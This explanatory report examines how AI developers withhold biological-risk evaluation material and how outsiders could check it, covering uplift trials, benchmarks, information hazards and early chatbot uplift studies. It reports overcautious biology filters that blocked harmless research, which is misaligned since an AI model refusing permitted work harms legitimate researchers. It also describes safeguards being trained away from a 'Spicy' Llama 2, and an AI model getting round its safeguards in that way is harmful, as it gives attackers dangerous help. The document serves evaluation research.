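# Redacted Evidence in AI Biological Risk Research and How It Can Be Checked

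## What developers withhold and what checking a finding requires

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), which covers a model's tests and risks. They keep much of the supporting material private, including the tasks, the rubrics (grading criteria) and the transcripts (full records of exchanges between users and the model). The usual reason is that a detailed test of weapons-making skill could teach some of that skill. Critics respond that nobody outside the company can then check or repeat the finding.

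A trial from April 2026 shows the difficulty. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described asking PhD-level biologists, none with a weapons or defence background, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Each had 16 working hours. The grading used a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each an error that would ruin the whole procedure.

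Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group, whose average appears only in a chart. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8 failures, a tenth of the 18, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that.

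Both parts of that conclusion depend on the 18 gates. Anthropic published none of them, so a reader of the card cannot tell what they test. Several may cover mistakes that a competent laboratory would notice and fix within a day, in which case 4.3 failures is more alarming than it looks. Or the rubric may miss the steps where real attempts go wrong, in which case even a perfect protocol would mean little.

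### Three kinds of study and the records they leave

The virus trial was an uplift study, which compares people who have AI access with people who do not. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as internet search. A study of this kind produces many records: the instructions, the rules for recruiting participants, the transcripts, the finished plans, the rubric and the graders' marks. The marks are used to calculate individual scores and then group averages, which are usually what the public sees. Such studies are slow, expensive and rare. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares seven developers and lists one study at Anthropic and none at the other six, although *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) mentions another for Meta's Llama 3.

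Benchmarks are cheaper and much more common. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. Its records are the questions, the answer key, the model's answers and the scores. The scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. Elicitation can change how models rank. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported updating a virology benchmark to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is plausible.

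In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. The records are the attack scenarios, the transcripts, and the experts' ratings and comments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the scenarios private but published its rating scale, which runs from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and a chart showing each reviewer's rating as a separate dot. The chart shows a disagreement among chemistry experts that a median would have hidden. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

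### Why the material stays private

Developers' main reason for withholding information is that it may pose an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set false information aside because the ways it does damage are often obvious. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs to work out the details alone.

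Bostrom describes an "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data can raise the risk even when it is already public. He argues that an attacker must search among countless ways of doing harm, so anything that narrows the search helps the attacker. A test may therefore be unsafe to publish even if it consists entirely of published facts, because it still reveals which facts a panel of specialists thought important.

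Concealing information can itself be risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. Bostrom gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also declined to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. A developer who cites an information hazard has therefore identified a type of risk but still needs to explain how large it is.

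Other motives can produce the same gaps. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, accept that developers may also need to protect proprietary methods. Ho and Berg found that model reports often omit important details that seem harmless, including the range of possible scores on a test, the elicitation methods and who did the red-teaming. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than take developers' results on trust. Redactions also extend beyond test items. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment covering all of the company's models, is public only in a redacted version. Readers can't tell whether an unexplained gap hides hazardous information, a trade secret or a weak method.

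When material really is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give it to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's attestation in the model report. An attestation is a signed public statement of what the party found after seeing the withheld material. Its value depends on what the party received and what the party did with that material.

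### Four ways to check a finding

"Checking" can mean several different things, and each needs different material.

| Check | Question it answers | Materials it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Do the conclusions follow from the numbers? | Individual scores by group, or at least group sizes, averages and spread; the analysis plan |
| Validity review | Do the tasks and rubric measure the danger? | Tasks or questions; rubric or answer key; a description of the feared misuse |
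| Rescoring | Would other graders give similar marks? | Original answers or transcripts; rubric and grading instructions; original marks |
| Replication | Does the result appear again? | Tasks; rubric; recruitment rules and time limits; elicitation details; access to a model; new participants where the study used people |

Reanalysis means recomputing a study's conclusions from its published numbers, and even a few averages allow some of it. In the virus trial, the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures, while participants using the older Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. It would be odd if the newer model were worse. Anthropic pointed out that the Opus 4.5 groups had four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, chance could also explain a good part of the gap. A difference of one failure between groups is therefore weak evidence, and the difference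 of 2.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 also calls for some caution. To go further, an analyst would want each participant's score and preferably a preregistration, which records the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan before the results are known. The rubric produced both a point total and a count of critical failures, and only a record made beforehand can show that nobody chose the headline measure after seeing the results.

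Recomputing scores cannot reveal a bad rubric. That takes a validity review, which judges whether the tasks and rubric measure the danger they are said to measure. The reviewer needs to read the test but does not need the participants' data. One of Anthropic's automated tests, for example, is meant to measure whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by gene-synthesis companies. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic conceded that the scoring may reject some valid designs and pass others that would not yield a working virus, and it plans to retire the test. It had already dropped a set of computational biology tasks from the Mythos Preview card over concerns about the task specifications and the scoring software. People with access to the items found these faults, which published scores would not have revealed.

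Testers can avoid part of the problem with a proxy task, a harmless task that requires skills similar to those of a dangerous one. For Mythos 5.1, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Anthropic could name the disease and describe the assignment openly. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist teams from those of generalist teams, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But five teams is a small sample, and a validity reviewer would still have to judge how closely the skills needed to protect a crop resemble those needed to build a weapon.

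In rescoring, new graders mark the original answers or transcripts. This matters most where the marks depend on personal judgment, as in red-teaming, where experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model themselves. Several reviewers of Mythos Preview thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might come partly from users failing to spot errors outside their own field. Graders from the relevant fields could test this by reading the transcripts. Because a good answer to a weapons-planning task is a weapons plan, the answers are likely to be among the hardest records to share.

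Replication, which means running the study again with new participants or models, is the most demanding way to check a finding. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a highly detailed model report may not make replication possible, because the model version, the evaluation or the scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and steers its work) may be private. The virus trial used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, which an outside laboratory cannot get just by signing up. Anthropic also moved on to Mythos 5 by June 2026, to 5.1 by September and to 5.2 by November, so an outside team that needed half a year to recruit biologists would have been studying a superseded model. Withheld tasks prevent comparisons between companies as well. Ho and Berg remarked that nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini would do on Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, although the two companies'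 models were about equally capable overall.

None of the four checks can replace another. Reanalysis can confirm a result that was scored with a useless rubric, and a study with a sound rubric can still produce a result that disappears when another twelve participants are tested. Anonymous scores reveal the least about biology of any of the records, but they allow only reanalysis. The other three checks require someone to see the tasks, the rubric or the answers.

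### Who relies on the findings

Developers are the first to use these findings, which help them decide what safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds. The lower one covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. The higher one, as of September 2026, covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but it placed the model below the higher threshold and described that judgment as much less clear than earlier ones. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but still restricted access to that model's more sensitive biology skills.

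Outsiders can question such verdicts to a limited extent. In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties, enlarge its studies with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. The commentator thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November model belonged below the higher threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have put it above. Anthropic could answer this fair question without publishing any tasks.

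Governments depend on the same evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Other scientists also need the findings, because they cannot improve on a test without seeing its design and faults.

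When a finding overstates the danger, legitimate researchers lose access to useful tools. Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, came with filters on biology requests. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% that August because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A later version, Fable 5.2, produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but it still refuses most biology research tasks, and organizations that want the less restricted model must apply for vetting. Badly tuned filters caused the false alarms, and an accurate risk finding would not have prevented them. But the filters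 exist because of the risk finding, so if it is wrong, they restrict researchers needlessly.

If a finding understates the danger, a developer may release a capable model with too little protection. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters later. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is often irreversible. Checking the finding after an irreversible release can still correct the record, but the model will remain available.

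## How hazardous the withheld material would be if published

Test material is hazardous to the extent that it gives an attacker something that is not already easy to find. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) proposed this standard for biological information in general. It compared a weapons project to a puzzle, in which publishing a piece does more harm when few others are missing, and publishing the piece that is hardest to discover does the most. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down.

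AI models have made some hazardous information easier to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they can give detailed instructions for making pathogens and toxins, help correct laboratory errors and supply some tacit knowledge. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, anticipated that language models might remove some of the barriers that earlier weapons programmes faced. Publishing a test's content adds less hazard the more of it a model can already supply. But developers train their public models to refuse such requests, so an attacker may not get from a chatbot what a tester got from the same model without safeguards. Experts also disagree about how much such information helps a novice, who would still need equipment, regulated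 materials and manual skill.

The danger also depends on the attacker. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know, or will soon rediscover, anything easy to work out, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never work out even a simple insight alone. Developers' tests mostly concern this second group. A state weapons laboratory might learn nothing from a rubric that could still help the novices whose abilities it was written to measure.

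### The materials one by one

Scores contain no instructions, although Bostrom noted that demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. A headline that a named model greatly helps novices might have some of that effect. Developers already publish such headlines, and the individual scores behind them would add almost no risk as long as nobody can identify the participants. Breaking the scores down by labelled step would add risk, because it would show where in the process the model helps most. Developers could replace the labels with numbers. For the virus trial of April 2026, Anthropic could list which of the 18 gates each participant failed, calling them gate 1 to gate 18. An analyst could then see whether everyone failed the same few gates without learning what those gates were.

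Test questions vary more in how hazardous they are. Many cover textbook facts, and a reader rarely learns much from a question without its answer. A whole set, however, creates an attention hazard. Bostrom observed that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary, and a good test of weapons skill has that same focus. Removing an organism's name or dropping the most hazardous questions reduces the risk. WMDP, a public benchmark, filtered its questions this way before release.

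An answer key can be considerably more hazardous, because experts who write troubleshooting questions may put practical knowledge into it that has never appeared in print. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warned in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that detailed protocols can reduce the tacit knowledge a procedure demands. Pannu, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Protocols and risks* that one published step-by-step protocol for engineering a coronavirus carried more risk than benefit, even though it was meant to help researchers study variants and vaccines. An answer key is usually more fragmentary than a protocol, which limits the danger. Publishing answers that models already get right also adds little danger, so the answers most worth protecting are those that models get wrong.

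Questions and answers together can serve as training data. The *International AI Safety Report* lists excluding pathogen data from training as one of the available safeguards. A published answer key could end up in a later training set and slightly weaken that safeguard.

A rubric for a weapons-planning task lists the necessary steps and weights them by importance. If it has critical-failure gates, it also identifies the errors that would ruin the result. Even if each criterion appears in some textbook, choosing and ranking them took expertise, and an attacker could use the list to check a plan. The full rubric is therefore one of the hardest items to justify publishing. Describing the rubric is much safer. For example, Anthropic could say how many of its 18 gates cover easily fixed mistakes without naming any of the gates.

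Transcripts range from harmless to more hazardous than the rubric. A novice's failed session may consist mostly of errors. A successful session with an unsafeguarded model may contain a usable plan and show how someone got it. This comes close to what Bostrom calls a template hazard, the risk of giving people something to imitate. Transcripts from tests of safeguards can also contain the requests that got past them, which attackers can use until the developer fixes the weakness. An editor can cut the biology out of a transcript, but new graders could then no longer grade it.

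The risk from publishing elicitation methods depends on who can use them. Reporting that testers gave a model a search tool, or how many hours they spent improving their prompts, can do little harm. Publishing a recipe for extra training that makes a model better at weapons biology is more hazardous, especially if the model is open-weight, because anyone can then apply the recipe. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders usually lack the access they would need to apply it.

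A threat model describes the feared misuse: who the attacker is, what they want to make and where an AI system would help. A fully detailed threat model is an outline of an attack that specialists have selected for plausibility. A general one, such as Anthropic's published lower threshold for known kinds of weapon, reveals almost nothing. A validity reviewer would need more detail than that, though perhaps not the full version.

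### Irreversible releases and hidden errors

A developer who withholds a rubric can still publish it later, but can't undo publication. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, pointed out that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a technological hazard. He also argued that repeating hazards that are already public does some harm, because each citation makes the dangerous details a little easier to find. Lewis and colleagues advised that uncertainty about the size of a hazard should usually lead to more caution, since underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. They added that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable. AI test results are such information, so the same reasoning supports both withholding a rubric from publication and showing it to someone who can judge it.

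The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory using methods from the open literature. Lewis and colleagues cite the same programme as an attention hazard, because American concern about bioterrorism had prompted it. Al-Qaeda never carried out the large-scale release it intended, so the published methods were not enough to give it a usable weapon.

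Withholding material can also hide a mistake about how dangerous it is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said existing antitoxins did not neutralize it. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence on the grounds that no antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues argued that this severely restricted the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterial strains, their tests contradicted the original findings, and an existing antitoxin did work. The reason for withholding the sequence was wrong, but without the withheld material outsiders could not easily check it. A developer that hides its rubric because a trial found the model dangerous could also be relying on a mistaken result that outsiders cannot easily check.

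The correction came from a few competent laboratories with access to the strains, and giving them that access was a much smaller step than publishing to the world. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish similarly wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. Limited sharing suits an answer key, because a handful of virologists could find most of the faults, but it is less suitable for individual scores, which statisticians anywhere could usefully examine and which hardly need protecting.

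Defenders outside the companies are less able to prepare when they cannot see where AI helps. In 2001 an Australian team reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might apply the method to smallpox, but other experts said the paper showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Still, Lewis and colleagues thought the case for disclosure was weaker for the mousepox work than for the toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization while the toxin looked more like a weapon of terror. By the same reasoning, a rubric for a contagious virus deserves more protection than one for a poison.

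Smith and Sandbrink raised the possibility that researchers with badly documented or fabricated data might invent security concerns to avoid sharing it. They wanted any exemption from openness to be verified, perhaps by peer reviewers. They also suggested partial measures, such as releasing redacted or simulated data, or publishing a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish the checksum of its rubric before a trial begins. A reviewer who later received the rubric in confidence could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it after seeing the results.

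### Scoring the hazard

Measuring how much a published rubric or answer key helps people would settle part of this dispute. Lewis and colleagues offered rules of thumb instead. In the RAND working paper's system, which has not been peer reviewed, researchers score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 5, and the averages, after some adjustment, place the project on a five-by-five grid. In the paper's hypothetical example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into an intermediate group, and the recommendation is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive datasets. Managers make the final decision and can consult an expert review board in hard cases.

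These numbers are judgments, not measurements of anyone's performance. The scale is also weakest for rare disasters. According to the working paper, a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall in the same bin, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Publishing a bioweapons rubric poses this kind of risk, with a small and unknown probability of a very large loss.

An experiment would give firmer evidence than a panel's score from 1 to 5, though its result would apply only roughly to weapons work. Researchers could set a harmless proxy task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and give the rubric to half of the participants. If that half did no better than the rest, the claim that rubrics are dangerous in themselves would look weaker. If it did much better, developers could cite the size of the improvement.

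### Reasons for secrecy other than hazard

The term "information hazard" is broad enough to cover motives unrelated to weapons. Bostrom's list includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property, and an "embarrassment hazard". A developer could therefore truthfully cite an information hazard when its only concern is commercial. Epoch AI, a research organization, has alleged that hazard does not explain everything developers leave out.

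Protecting the test is a better reason to withhold its questions. If they get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that benchmarks can overstate ability in this way. This concern applies equally to tests on harmless subjects, and it ends once the developer retires the test, whereas a dangerous answer key may stay dangerous for years. Anthropic's plan to retire its DNA-design test therefore offers a way to distinguish the two motives, because withholding the retired items would need another justification.

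The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This legal risk is greatest in uplift studies that involve real-world tasks, which is one reason researchers often use harmless proxies instead. Legal risk does not always reflect practical hazard. A company's lawyers may advise against releasing a document that would not help anyone build a weapon, because they cannot predict how a prosecutor would read it.

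Governments also classify much of the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI. A test that draws on classified advice has to stay secret, even if its developer would rather publish it. Many countries presume that ordinary biology should be open. A 1985 US directive held that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Smith and Sandbrink recount that a 1946 US law made all information about them "restricted data" until the government formally declassified it. Governments can also use export controls, as the Dutch government tried to do with bird flu research. Critics have called both classification and export controls inappropriate for the life sciences.

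These reasons for withholding material limit outside checking in different ways. A confidentiality agreement can protect a trade secret or an unused test question while a reviewer reads it, but the reviewer would still need a security clearance to read classified material and might still face legal risk in running the study again.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, set out which parts of a biological safety test its members thought they could share. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* divides 18 items into three tiers. The first is for the public. The second is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors. The third is for those directly responsible for managing the risk, chiefly the developer and sometimes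 a government agency. Eight items can change tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Item | Main conditions | Can change with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | No hazardous details of the threat model | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | General field; the subfield may stay private | No |
| Public | High-level evaluation methods | Type of study and general content; one sample question for a benchmark, without hazardous details | No |
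| Public | Methods of public benchmarks | In full | No |
| Public | Participant profile | Expertise in biology and experience with AI | No |
| Public | Models tested | No undue attention to especially vulnerable models | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Harmless examples only | Yes |
| Public | Analysis methodology | Enough to assess the results, without misuse-relevant details | Yes |
| Public | Key high-level findings | Includes human performance; exploitable weaknesses wait for a fix | Yes |
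| Public | Public benchmark results | In full | No |
| Public | Study limitations | Includes statistical power and possible bias | No |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models | Mostly private for very large threats | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth evaluation methods | Those of uplift studies may stay entirely private | No |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis and interpretation | Some of it may be public in general terms | Yes |
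| Trusted networks | Model enhancements (elicitation) | Effort and general principles may be public | Yes |
| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities | Wider sharing after a fix or a set time, such as 12 months | Yes |
| Private | Training data used to improve biology scores | Developers may say what they excluded | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Sharing with trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile | No |

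The Forum does not specifically mention rubrics, answer keys, transcripts or individual participants' scores. Rubrics and answer keys would presumably count as in-depth methods or private datasets. Individual scores are harder to classify because the Forum wants public reports to state how participants performed, and thinks this is unlikely to add risk, but does not specify whether an average is enough.

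The Forum recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them entirely private. It gives no reason specific to these studies, and the rule covers much harmless material, such as recruitment procedures and time limits. Anthropic has already published some of these details for its virus trial. If a developer followed the recommendation strictly, the public could do little more than a partial reanalysis. The Forum cites both hazard and proprietary concerns for placing material in the second and third tiers, so readers cannot tell from an item's tier whether it is dangerous. The tiers reflect the thinking of the Forum's member firms, which are among the companies whose findings outsiders want to check.

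The experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of their elicitation methods. Many favored publication because the details help readers interpret a score and help other teams reproduce it. Others worried that publication could draw attention to dangerous capabilities and make misuse easier. The Forum found too little consensus to put these details in the public tier, though it suggested that developers might disclose the hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. Readers could then judge whether the testers had made a serious effort, but other laboratories would still lack the detail needed to repeat the test.

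If a developer decides what to publish based on its results, readers can sometimes infer those results from what it withholds. For example, if it routinely names the subfield it tested and then stops, an attentive reader may guess that the test found something. Following fixed rules about what to publish would avoid this, but the developer would occasionally release or withhold too much.

The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that publication carries less risk if the tests found no such ability, and that outsiders need the evidence to check the safety claim. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Findings of danger would then get the least public scrutiny, even though those findings justify restrictions on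 legitimate researchers.

The argument for openness when a model cannot help an attacker works best for transcripts, since such a model will mostly produce unhelpful conversations. It works less well for rubrics and answer keys, because experts wrote them and their contents stay the same however badly the model performs. By Lewis and colleagues' standard, publishing an answer can even be more hazardous when every model fails the question, because it gives an attacker something they cannot get from a model. A developer that claims its model cannot help would therefore have good grounds to publish its participants' scores and, after a check for exceptions, most of its transcripts, while showing the answer key only to reviewers.

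## The first chatbot uplift studies, 2023–2024

Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers published four studies of whether chatbots could help people obtain or use a biological weapon. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date, and so are the findings about what AI can do. The studies matter here as history because outsiders argued over them in detail. Some of those arguments relied only on published material, while others could not be resolved without information the researchers had withheld.

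### Two exercises without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice, Rocha and colleagues, describes a one-hour exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without graduate training in science split into three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and other chatbots, and asked how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens, pointed to published laboratory protocols, and suggested how to obtain materials and skilled help. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents accessible to untrained people as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, but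 attributed this mainly to the shortage of publicly known viruses capable of causing one.

The paper contains no scores. Its methods section describes a qualitative classroom exercise without preregistration, repeated prompts or detailed records. The researchers worked from what each group reported at the end, so no one could reanalyze or rescore the results, and even a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement would have had little to read. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so even a perfect record might not have separated the chatbots' contribution from the search engines'. However, the paper outlines the students' questions, and anyone could have repeated the exercise with the same public chatbots and added a group that had only a search engine.

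A few months later, an overlapping team ran a more structured test. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours pretending to be bioterrorists seeking a historical influenza virus. The team chose a virus that would probably fail to spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

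Participants questioned the ordinary version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 and a version nicknamed "Spicy", which developers had trained further, for about $200, to stop refusing requests. Participants were told to make their evil purpose obvious. The researchers reasoned that a future model with reliable safeguards would refuse such blatant requests, so the ordinary Llama 2 could stand in for it, and Spicy would show what happens when someone removes the safeguards. Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to make their purpose obvious. The ordinary model almost always refused them, and Spicy almost always tried to help.

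To score the results, the team privately mapped several ways of obtaining the virus, listed the key information each one required and compared the chat logs with the list. No participant found everything needed for any route, though one came very close. The Spicy model could supply every item that participants had missed when the researchers asked the right question. By the team's own tests, a user able to recognize the model's mistakes could get through the easiest route in 30 minutes, but participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations.

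Gopal and colleagues withheld the routes, the checklist and most of the chat logs. They published a chart with one bubble for each piece of key information, its label redacted, and one small red pepper for each participant who had found it. This is similar to reporting the virus trial's 18 gates by number. But readers cannot tell from the counts how close "very close" was. The missing item could have been one search away or the hardest of all to find. The abstract also says "some participants" found nearly all the key information, whereas the results section describes one near miss and several people who made progress. Readers would need the checklist to decide which wording is fairer. Gopal and colleagues offered further chat logs, case by case, to readers with legitimate interests, but did not mention sharing the checklist. Without it, a new grader could not repeat the original marking.

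### Objections and replies

The best-known attack on this research is a long pseudonymous essay from 2023. Its author checked the citations behind the bioweapons claims in a policy paper that advised against openly releasing some highly capable models. The essay argued that evidence for such claims must show both that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in laboratory work or materials, a model that removes the remaining 0.1% changes very little.

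Neither MIT exercise met the first condition, because neither had an internet-only group. The essay's author ran a handful of Google searches and came to believe that most of the classroom study's alarming material was easy to find. Policy papers had nonetheless cited that study as evidence that chatbots make weapons easier to develop.

The missing control group was a design flaw that publishing every transcript would not have fixed. The transcripts would show what the models told people, but not what the same people would have found with a search engine. Secrecy did not prevent the use of a control group. The hackathon team could have scored one against the same private checklist and published a second set of peppers.

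One of the hackathon paper's co-authors replied and accepted much of this. The co-author wrote that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main claim, which was about future models. A second co-author was unsure how the models compared with Google, because they helped with planning but also misled people, and hoped that a controlled study at RAND would help.

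The essay had anticipated the appeal to future models, arguing that if the claim is about later systems, an experiment on Llama 2 adds little and the authors should argue directly for their forecast. The first co-author called this a reasonable criticism and answered that a demonstration makes the point clearer to policymakers. That may be a reason to stage a demonstration, but policymakers could easily mistake it for a measurement.

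The co-author noted that the team might still be able to fix the study's design by running a search-only group, because the paper had omitted most details of how to obtain the virus. If the paper had included those details, new participants could have looked up the answers.

A second complaint concerned an omission that the risk of misuse does not explain. The team had given the Spicy model extra training on virology papers, and critics of the paper's first version objected that the dangerous knowledge might have come from those papers. In a November 2023 revision, Gopal and colleagues added that this training had not appreciably improved the model. A co-author said the team had been able to assess this, but the revised paper does not compare the model with and without the training. Reporting how many checklist items each version of the model could supply would have been enough, and would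 have given an attacker no useful information.

Only one of the essay's complaints was directly about hidden evidence. The author thought the best support for the policy paper came from Anthropic, which had written in 2023 that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone. Experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the company's models, but Anthropic published neither the data nor an account of how it had reached that judgment. Readers could not tell whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time searching the internet, so, unlike with the hackathon, they could not judge whether the design was flawed.

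An employee of SecureBio, the organization behind much of the MIT work, defended some secrecy, writing that people who study biological risk often base their views partly on examples they consider too dangerous to share. The employee admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. The essayist responded that an organization that uses secret evidence to argue for new laws should invite trusted opponents to examine that evidence and pay them for their time. The hackathon checklist would have suited such a review.

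The essay also accused Open Philanthropy, a major funder, of paying for research that would always reach the same conclusion. Several readers thought this went too far. A narrower version of the charge holds for both exercises, because neither had a control group and so neither could have shown that a chatbot was no better than Google.

### RAND's planning teams

In January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a controlled comparison of attack planning with and without a chatbot. The study's preliminary report, published in 2023, had found that models could produce worrying text but left the practical effect to future research. For the full study, 12 teams of three people each wrote a plan for a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member. Each of the four scenarios had a different type of attacker,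 such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, called LLM A or LLM B.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND then calculated each plan's viability score as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which keeps a high operational score from fully making up for a very low biological one.

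| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 below the average for internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, so if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

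Mouton and colleagues printed a score for every team, so anyone can check this result. A t-test that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts gives the same p-value of 0.64, and comparing teams only within the same scenario gives 0.59. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit. RAND acknowledged that it could detect only differences of about one point and would have needed ten times the sample to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

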